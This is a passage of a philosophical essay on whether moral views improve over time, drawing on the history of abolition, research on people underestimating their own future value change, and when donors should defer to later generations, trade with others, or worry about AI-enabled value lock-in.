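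Newspapers may have brought the captives themselves closer to readers. Eltis has records of 579 rebellions and attacks on slave ships or their boats. Almost four-fifths took place between 1726 and 1800, when traders carried just under half of all the captives. In 1702–04 the shipping paper *Lloyd's List* reported none of the five revolts on English ships known from other sources, but by the 1740s it reported revolts often. Part of the increase in recorded revolts therefore comes from increased reporting. Eltis's argument depends on that increase in reporting, because he thinks reports of resistance helped turn readers against the trade.

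Changing responses to one argument also support him. In 1700 the New England judge Samuel Sewall argued that people who condemned the enslavement of New Englanders in North Africa should not enslave Africans. His contemporaries rejected his argument. In 1792 the politician Charles James Fox asked Parliament how it would react if a Bristol ship bought French aristocrats and sold them in Jamaica. By then, defenders of the slave trade replied only that it was profitable and that Africans were better off in the Americas. Eltis notes that the second reply almost concedes that Africans' welfare counts.

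Brown and Eltis disagree less than they seem to, because Eltis mostly explains why the public was ready to listen, and Brown mostly explains why people acted when they did. Brown now gives more weight than he once did to Enlightenment ideas and to the new respect for strong feeling. He also emphasises that many people felt uneasy about slavery long before they did anything about it. If that is right, much of the progress consisted of people acting on an old conviction, which is encouraging evidence of their willingness to act but weaker evidence of their ability to make moral discoveries.

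Eltis and Brown differ over how far abolition would have spread by itself. Eltis points out that the Netherlands ended slavery with little popular campaigning, which suggests a general change of attitude. Brown attributes the abolition of the Dutch, French and Portuguese slave trades to British diplomatic and military pressure, and thinks that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. The timing supports Brown. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it for good until 1848.

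We can't rerun history, so nobody can settle whether abolition was inevitable. Hindsight also makes what happened seem more likely than it was, and the historian Sean Wilentz finds an air of inevitability in most accounts of the end of American slavery. The safest conclusion is that changing attitudes made abolition possible, but that without the British campaign it could have come much later, or not at all in some places.

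That conclusion doesn't make abolition any less of an improvement. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin partly because mould got into a dish, and penicillin still works. But a chance discovery isn't evidence of a reliable process of discovery. The later reforms also provide less evidence of such a process than they seem to, because they grew out of abolition. Brown says that the nineteenth-century movement for women's rights came directly out of the antislavery campaign, and that the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely. These four reforms may therefore be one success and its consequences rather than four separate successes for moral progress.

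### Apparent regress

Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to Forethought, factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. This is an enormous regress for anyone who thinks animals' suffering matters a lot, but not for those who think only human beings matter, though they might still object to the pollution.

The fall in family size is harder to judge. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, so they count a smaller population of happy people as a loss. Forethought calculates that if American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Others think nothing is lost when people are never born, and many count smaller families as progress because women have more control over their lives. Forethought also lists the growth of imprisonment, consumerism and excessive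 caution about new technology as changes for the worse on a utilitarian view, but accepts that utilitarians could dispute every item.

The Victorian missionary would have a different list, with the decline of churchgoing at the top. Each of these critics can find considerable decline by their own standards. People may underestimate the decline because pointing to a moral loss often means defending a view that has become unpopular, so many who see one keep quiet.

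Some changes are moral regress by almost everyone's standards. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers during the Second World War, and the Soviet camps held about six million people in 1946, long after Europeans had taken pride in ending slavery. These reversals did not last, but Germany's ended because it lost the war.

Factory farming differs from these reversals. Brown thinks most people already know that eating animals is cruel and do it because everyone else does. If so, opinion about animals may have improved while their treatment got worse, because new technology made cruel farming cheap and kept it out of sight. A donor needs to know about both opinion and treatment, since people with better opinions and worse conduct may not spend the donor's money any better.

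### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Most famous reforms had help from the people they benefited. Workers went on strike, women marched, and enslaved people ran away or rebelled. Eltis thinks that without enslaved people's resistance, abolition would probably not have happened when it did, and perhaps not at all. Forethought argues that this makes past reform a poor guide to problems whose victims cannot take part. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot campaign against it. People who might have been born cannot complain that nobody created them. Engineers may one day design digital minds that serve willingly and enjoy it, and these minds would never object even if the arrangement were wrong.

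We can't safely infer from past reforms that society will deal with these cases. If those reforms came mostly from victims' own testimony and protest, we should expect much less reform where there is none. Similarly, a drug that works in adults may not work in infants, because it may depend on something that infants lack.

Outsiders do sometimes act on a group's behalf without being asked. Most British abolitionists had never been slaves, and Brown says that none of them took much interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals, which cannot campaign for themselves. But these laws tend to protect pets better than chickens, which suggests that sympathy depends more on familiarity than on need.

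### Foreseeing one's own changes

People might make up for some of this uncertainty if they could predict how much their own values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) tested whether they can in *The End of History Illusion*. Participants were aged 18 to 68, about 80% were women, and most were recruited through a television show's website. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared people's predictions with the reports of people ten years older. For example, they compared the changes 18-year-olds expected by 28 with the changes 28-year-olds reported since 18.

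At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. In the table, a coefficient of zero would mean that predictions matched reports, and a more negative coefficient means a larger gap relative to the variation between people.

| What participants rated | Participants | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Five personality traits | 7,519 | −0.14 |
| The importance of ten values, such as success and security | 2,717 | −0.46 |
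| Favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and best friend | 7,130 | −0.19 |

The gap was largest for values, which matter most here. It narrowed with age but was still −0.34 for people over 50. In a smaller experiment, 170 people would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert next week by their favourite band from ten years ago.

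Soon after the paper came out, Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the researchers had not followed anyone over time. They relied on people's memories of their former selves, so perhaps people correctly predict how much they will change and exaggerate how much they have changed already.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They used data on 3,808 other adults who had taken a personality test in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. The agreement between the two sets of results was 0.52, where 1 means no change. People's current personality agreed with the one they remembered to almost the same degree, at 0.51, but agreed more closely with the one they predicted, at 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change.

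This reply is weaker than it looks. Two tests taken nine years apart will differ partly because of moods and careless answers, which have less effect when someone gives both sets of answers in one sitting. Real change may therefore have been smaller than 0.52 suggests, and nearer to what people predicted. The comparison also covered only personality, not values, where the gap was much larger. The results for favourites and best friends are harder to attribute to faulty memory, because few people forget who their best friend was.

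People may also predict little change because they don't know which way they will change. Someone who is equally likely to become more or less ambitious might sensibly predict no change. To test this, the researchers asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and found the same gap.

The studies give people some reason to expect their values to change more than they can imagine, though how much they underestimate the change is uncertain. The studies don't show whether the change will be for the better. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people find change hard to contemplate because they like to think their present values are admirable. A 40-year-old who endows a fund and expects to agree with its purpose at 50 may well be wrong, but the disagreement could arise because they have become wiser or because they have become more comfortable.

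### Telling learning from drift

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has tried to help people make choices that will still look good after further moral progress. Some readers objected that later generations will judge us harshly only because they will be different, and that we call the acceptance of homosexuality progress only because we live after it. Karnofsky replies in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that he means changes the reader would count as progress, not whatever changes happen to come. They might count as progress because they come closer to an objective truth, or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning.

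He calls himself a quasi-realist. He doesn't think that morality is objective, but he cares a great deal about what he would think after learning and reflecting more, much as someone can believe that taste in art is subjective and still want to improve their own. In the terms used here, this is close to idealising subjectivism. He tells readers who feel that the acceptance of homosexuality was only a random change that he and they simply disagree deeply.

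Karnofsky shows that the idea of moral progress makes sense without moral realism, but he does not offer a test that would persuade a doubter. His examples rely on intuitions that the reader's own society helped to form. A better test would use facts about how a change in moral opinion came about, which people could check without first agreeing on whether the change was good. Four possible signs that such a change came from learning are worth testing on abolition.

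**The earlier person would accept the reasons if shown them.** This mark works well for many beliefs about witches, since someone who learned what causes storms would usually stop blaming old women for them. It works less well for slavery. In 1700 Sewall failed to convince people with much the same reasons that Fox gave in 1792. Abolition therefore fails the mark for that audience if actual agreement is required. It may pass if the mark requires agreement only after a fair hearing, but then we have to decide what counts as fair. The mark can also be too easy to meet, because a skilful demagogue can persuade people with reasons they should not accept.

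**The change follows new facts or corrected inconsistencies.** Abolition meets this test fairly well. Defenders had claimed that slaves were captives from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. According to Brown, people came to treat this as a convenient fiction in the mid-eighteenth century. Fox's question about French aristocrats exposed an inconsistency. But campaigners also relied on making people look at what they already knew, as with their diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. The diagram may have prompted the kind of vivid attention that Carlsmith's Denny lacked when he chose the piano, though it did not exactly supply a new fact.

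Consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting views to give up. Someone who objects to the enslavement of English sailors but not of Africans can become consistent by opposing both or by accepting both. People who love dogs and eat pigs have the same choice. To explain why one correction was better, we need a further view about what matters, which partly brings back the circularity.

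**Independent groups reach the same view.** Agreement is much better evidence when people have not copied one another. Suppose each group has a 60% chance of answering a two-sided moral question correctly, and you start with no opinion. If five groups reach the same answer independently, the chance that it is right is about 88%. If four of them copied the fifth, it is still 60%. By this measure, agreement on abolition is weak evidence. French writers such as Montesquieu criticised slavery, but Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting campaigners in London, and British power did much to spread abolition elsewhere. Even groups that never meet can agree for a bad reason if similar economies reward them for the same belief.

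**A change in moral opinion is more suspect if it merely serves the interests of those who adopt it.** We have more reason to suspect a planter who concludes that slavery is kind than a shopper who gives up slave-grown sugar. British taxpayers bore heavy costs for abolition, so it is hard to dismiss their government's new principles as greed. The test has to allow for mixed motives, because Brown thinks that nearly every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition. Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity, and Clarkson wanted to make his name. Later, European governments used the fight against slavery as an excuse to colonise Africa.

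Self-interest doesn't make a belief false, though. Enslaved people who thought slavery was wrong stood to gain from its end, and they were right. Nor does sacrifice make a belief true, since people have ruined themselves to persecute heretics. This mark is most useful for spotting beliefs that people hold only as long as it is convenient.

A realist can treat all four marks as fallible evidence that opinion has moved towards the truth. An idealising subjectivist can use the test of accepted reasons and the test of facts and consistency almost unchanged, because both concern what a person would come to think under better conditions. But she must apply them to herself. A Victorian missionary should ask whether she herself, rather than an average Victorian, would accept the reasons for giving up missions.

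Independent agreement helps her only when it comes from people who started with concerns like hers, such as other devout missionaries who separately concluded that hospitals did more good. She can use the interest test to check whether comfort, flattery or another influence she would not endorse has shaped her thinking or that of the people she consults.

A simple subjectivist can use the marks only to check her beliefs about how to get what she wants, unless she already cares about having good reasons for wanting it.

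## When deferral is warranted

Even a Victorian who is convinced that later people have learned something about morality has more to check before she leaves them her money. Deferring to a later agent makes sense to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. The later agent shares the earlier agent's aim, or knows better what to aim at.
2. The later agent's values changed through a process that the earlier agent can endorse.
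3. The later agent will act on its judgement.
4. The resources will reach it.
5. The opportunity will still exist.

The last two apply to any plan that involves waiting, including a fund tied to its founder's purpose. Someone who defers to a wiser contemporary can almost ignore them. The first two determine whose judgement to follow, and each view of value requires them for different reasons.

| View | The later agent's aim | The process of change |
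|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | Must match the earlier agent's present aim | Matters only for predicting what the later agent will want |
| Idealising subjectivism | Must be closer than the present aim to what the earlier agent would want after reflection | Essential, because the process gives the conclusion its authority |
| Moral realism | Must be more likely to be correct | Serves as evidence that the later agent is closer to the truth |

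Donors can't inspect the conclusions of people who don't exist yet, so in practice realists also have to judge by the process, though in principle they could welcome a correct moral view that spread by luck. People who, like Soares, want to let others choose their own future don't need agreement about aims, but they would object if someone had indoctrinated the people choosing.

None of the conditions has to be certain, but small doubts add up. If the last three each have an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 73%. That is low enough to cancel the later person's advantage in MacAskill's example, unless the money grows in the meantime.

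### Deferring in part

People can leave some decisions to later agents and keep others. The most familiar arrangement is to defer on facts but not on goals. Forethought observes that politicians do this when they choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. Similarly, trustees charged with making converts may be free to choose the means but not the goal.

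Facts and ends are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose a founder leaves money for "the deserving poor" because she believes idleness causes most poverty. If her trustees learn that illness causes much more of it, they have to decide whether helping the sick corrects her mistake or replaces her aim.

A donor can also defer on some moral questions and not others. Someone may be sure that torture is wrong but have no idea how to compare a long life with several short ones. They could forbid the recipients to fund torture and let them settle everything else. This prohibition would leave nearly every other use of the money open. But people may protect whatever they feel surest of, and someone who persecuted heretics in 1600 felt sure that persecution was right. It helps to protect only convictions that have survived argument with well-informed opponents, which the persecutor's probably had not.

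A third option is to hand over a decision while keeping the right to take it back. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends something similar for major new laws and institutions, which would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements came into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

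The value of a right to revoke depends on how well its holder can distinguish learning from drift. Suppose a donor's present aims are worth 0.5, and the recipients' aims have a 70% chance of being worth 0.7 and a 30% chance of being worth 0.2. An irrevocable gift is then worth 0.55. If the donor can take the money back in exactly the bad cases, the gift is worth 0.64. If the donor also mistakes half of the good cases for bad ones and takes the money back in those, the gift is worth 0.57. If more than about 64% of improvements look like mistakes, the donor would do better without the right.

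A donor's right to take the money back is more useful over a few years, while the donor is alive and can ask the recipients to explain themselves, than over centuries. A pious European of 1600 would have mistaken most of our moral improvements for decay, so giving him that right might have done more harm than good.

### Four cases

The Victorian who cares about both missions and children's health should divide her fortune. Later people will still want to save children and will be better at it, so on any of the three views she can leave them the money for children's health. What she should do with the rest depends on why she funds missions. If she would keep funding them even after learning that something else was better, she should reserve the rest for missions and let trustees choose the means.

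Most missionaries, however, fund missions because they think people's souls are really in danger. A Victorian who thinks this can't treat later unbelief as a difference in taste, because either she or the unbelievers are wrong. If she doesn't know which, she could leave the money to a society of devout missionaries and let them change its purpose. They would start from concerns like hers, so if they abandoned missions after careful thought, she would have some reason to think she would have done so too.

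The second case is a realist who doesn't know whether it is good to create additional happy people. This realist has an unusually strong reason to defer, because population ethics is a young field and a correct answer would hold for donor and recipient alike. The third condition is the weak point. People who never come into existence can't object, so a later society might discover that it ought to create them and still not do so. The realist should therefore give the money to people who have shown that they change what they do when they change their minds, and let them decide the question about population. Some of the money should fund research now, since later people will know more only if someone does that research.

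Suppose a donor thinks that preventing extreme suffering matters far more than creating any amount of happiness. She has thought about the main objections for years, but she doesn't regard her view as correct for everyone. Few later people will share it, and more reflection probably won't change her mind. She should either spend her money on neglected opportunities now or save it with people who share her view, rather than leave it to later people in general. She should still defer to others about facts, such as which animals feel pain.

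If the same donor thought her view was true for everyone, the fact that few people share it would be evidence against it. Many people have considered the same arguments and rejected the conclusion, so unless she has some reason to think she judged better than they did, she should leave more of the decision to others.

The fourth person is a young lawyer who defends tenants and has an offer from a firm that evicts them. She expects that after ten years of high pay and friendly colleagues she will think of tenants as a nuisance. All three views count against deferring to her future self. A simple subjectivist wants to protect her present aim, an idealising subjectivist would not endorse this way of changing her mind, and a realist has no reason to think that a salary would bring her closer to the truth. If she takes the job, she should commit part of her future pay to a tenants' charity now,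 in a way she can't easily undo.

She should still let her later self decide where to live and what to do at weekends. She might also learn something from the job, for instance that some evictions protect other tenants. Lawyers who have left the firm can tell her what they learned there. If they still defend its work when they no longer gain from it, she has some reason to think her expected change of mind would not be pure corruption.

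### When one is unsure which view is true

Few people are certain whether moral realism is true. One response is to average each option's value across the competing views, weighting each view by one's credence in it. For a donor who is unsure whether realism or simple subjectivism is true, with a 0.6 chance of success now and 0.8 later, the averages are as follows.

| Credence in realism | Spending now | Handing over | Reserving |
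|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

If realism and simple subjectivism are equally likely, reserving is best. Compared with reserving, handing over gains 0.16 if realism is true but loses 0.40 if simple subjectivism is true. Handing over is therefore justified only if realism is at least 2.5 times as likely as simple subjectivism, a credence in realism of about 0.71. With these figures, spending now is never the best option, because reserving is better under both views.

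All this assumes that a unit of value under realism is worth the same as a unit under simple subjectivism. But the two scales measure different things, and neither view provides a way to convert between them. If a realist unit counts ten times as much, the donor should hand the money over once their credence in realism passes 20%, whereas the threshold is about 96% if it counts a tenth as much.

Some realists would set the rate extremely high. They hold that nothing, or almost nothing, matters without irreducible moral facts, so people should act as if such facts exist even if they probably don't. A donor who accepted this could hand over a fortune with only a 1% credence in realism.

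Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager and argues against it with a story about an angel named Martha, who knows whether there are moral facts of this kind. If there are, she will give you $100. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. The wager implies that someone who is 99% sure nothing matters and 1% sure of realism should accept, because the burning would happen only if nothing matters. Carlsmith thinks the deal is plainly terrible.

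Carlsmith makes the same point about less extreme wagers. Suppose you have a 10% credence that irreducible moral facts exist, a 1% credence that things matter without them, and an 89% credence that nothing matters. Martha offers you a red button that saves one life if the irreducible facts exist and a blue one that saves nine lives if they don't. Counting only lives saved if things matter, the red button saves 0.10 lives on average and the blue one 0.09. You would therefore choose a 10% chance of saving one person over a 90% chance of saving nine. Carlsmith suggests that people who balk at this don't really hold the credences and weights they started with.

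He also argues that people can care about things even if nothing matters in the realist's sense. He imagines three tribes that protect the same kind of temple. The first thinks a god floats above each temple, the second thinks the temples are the god, and the third no longer believes in the god but still loves the temples. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the first two tribes' temples if he may burn all thousand of the third's. The deal looks good only if the tribes agree to count only how well the god is protected, and the third tribe has no reason to agree. Similarly, someone who counts only realist value has decided in advance to ignore what they would care about if realism were false.

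Carlsmith's argument is a good reason to reject an enormous exchange rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is one to one. He thinks the scales are easiest to compare when someone would hold the same moral theory whether or not realism is true, since a saved life can then count equally either way. The donor deciding whether to reserve the money or hand it over is not in that position, because the two views recommend different aims. A donor who finds no exchange rate credible could split the money in proportion to their credence in each view, reserving half and handing over half if the odds are even. This avoids comparing the scales, but the donor can no longer claim to be maximising anything.

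Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a more moderate reason to act as if moral views will converge, which is that you may be able to do more good if they do. If they won't converge and you hold a billionth of the world's power, you might become a hundred times as powerful and increase the value of the future by a millionth of what it would be if you controlled everything. But suppose people, aliens and AI systems would mostly converge under good conditions, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best possible future. You could then do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. MacAskill thinks a person who devotes their life to the problem can raise it by more than that.

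This argument also needs an exchange rate between value with convergence and value without it. It assumes that a millionth of the best future by your own values is worth the same as a millionth of the best future on which everyone would converge. But it avoids the worst feature of the realist's wager, because it gives real weight to the possibility that people would not converge.

### When time is short

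Waiting for better judgement is pointless if someone else settles the matter first. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a value lock-in makes the donor's money useless, and the figures for handing over and reserving the money are otherwise unchanged. The realist above would still do much better by handing the money to people who will use it in 12 years than by spending it now (0.56 versus 0.30). The simple subjectivist gains less from waiting and should not reserve the money for more than five years.

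MacAskill has revised his 2020 view that the most influential people had probably not been born yet. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent several years informally comparing forecasts extrapolated from broad trends with forecasts based on the details of a process, such as the exponential spread of a virus. He thinks the second kind has done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also argues that AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once.

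By January 2026 he had gone further, writing in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that the transition to superintelligence will be the most consequential period in human history and is beginning now. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. By the definitions in his earlier work, this makes the present pivotal, but highly influential only if people now understand enough to use their opportunities well.

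Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how AI could make values permanent. Until now, rulers have died and been replaced by successors with different values. A future government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. Rulers might also stop ageing, or design the minds of the generation that replaces them. A government could start without all these methods. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty.

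MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking over. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it leaves about two-thirds of the variance remaining. It supports acting sooner than his 2020 paper did, but some questions of value may not be settled soon.

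A donor who fears lock-in does not have to try to lock in their own values first. *Viatopia* recommends aiming for a state of society that is on track for an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. MacAskill compares this to a teenager who has no career in mind but gets an education, or to lost travellers who climb a hill to look around. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he added that locking in today's best guesses would risk locking in errors that nobody can see yet.

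*How to Make the Future Better* suggests several ways to keep choices open, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power and delaying any division of the resources in space. A realist can support these measures because moral inquiry needs time. A subjectivist with ordinary power can too, because any lock-in will probably favour somebody else's values. Carlsmith likewise thinks that reaching a wise future, in which people understand such questions better, is a reasonably good goal on many views of morality.

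A simple subjectivist who could take permanent control would not gain in the same way. As *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes, such a person might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a later fascist regime. People will therefore unite behind measures that keep choices open only while none of them expects to win outright.

Even people who want to keep choices open can disagree about when to act. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argues for pausing AI development now, because many chances to improve the future will disappear early in the transition. Another replies that a pause two years later might do ten times as much good, because AI could by then help with the thinking. The second participant is relying on a pause still being possible then, which is the fifth condition for deferral.

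### Trading instead of deferring

In the same thread, Moorhouse lists several ways someone could be content for the future to follow values other than their own. They might want whatever is truly valuable and trust later people to find it, or want what they would value after reflection and expect later people to reach something close enough. Both are forms of deferral. But someone might also keep their present values and expect to get what they want through trade.

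The philosopher Toby Ord calls such exchanges moral trade. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop dropping litter, both think the world has improved, though neither has accepted the other's judgement.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to galaxies. In their example, most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have every other galaxy that humanity can reach, about eight billion according to MacAskill. The majority would get nearly everything it wants from one galaxy. The utilitarians would lose about an eight-billionth of what they could have had, rather than the half they would lose if every galaxy were split equally.

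Trade works this well only when people want different resources. If Annie and Bob each wanted every galaxy for the worship of a different god, they could not strike such a bargain, even though their values would look more alike than those of the utilitarians and the majority. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both sides, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society whose members have both. Forethought doubts that such combinations will be common among groups that each want as much as possible of something very specific.

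Some bargains also need many people to take part at once. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people who care somewhat about a shared moral good but more about their own pleasures can all gain by agreeing to fund it. For example, suppose each of 1,000 people values a pound spent on themselves at 1, and a pound that anyone spends on ending factory farming at 0.01. Each person acting alone will keep their pound, but if they all agree to give it, each gets 10 units of value instead of 1.

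The donor with the rare view about suffering has much to gain from trade. If other people can prevent a great deal of suffering while giving up little themselves, she can pay them to do it without persuading them to share her view. She also has more to fear from threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless she hands over her money, and if even a few such threats were carried out, the harm could, by her standards, outweigh the good that trade had done. So she has a strong reason to support laws against such threats, though Forethought is unsure whether all sides would accept them. Trade can also fail if a few people hold all the power, or if a majority bans something that only a minority values.

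Bargains between generations face another difficulty, because the earlier generation has to pay before the later one exists and can promise anything in return. If the Victorian gives her fortune to the people of 1980, they may fund a few missions out of gratitude, but they don't have to.

The Victorian can get around this by leaving her fortune in trust. In 1980, the trustees could offer 95% of it to a city that agrees to spend the other 5% on missions. Because the trustees and the city exist at the same time, they can hold each other to the terms. She could also bargain during her lifetime with someone who prefers hospitals, and they could endow mission hospitals together.

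Unlike deferral, trade does nothing to correct mistaken values. If someone who wants to persecute others bargains well, the result is more persecution. People who are content with their values can rely on trade, but those who suspect their values are wrong still have a reason to let a better judge decide.
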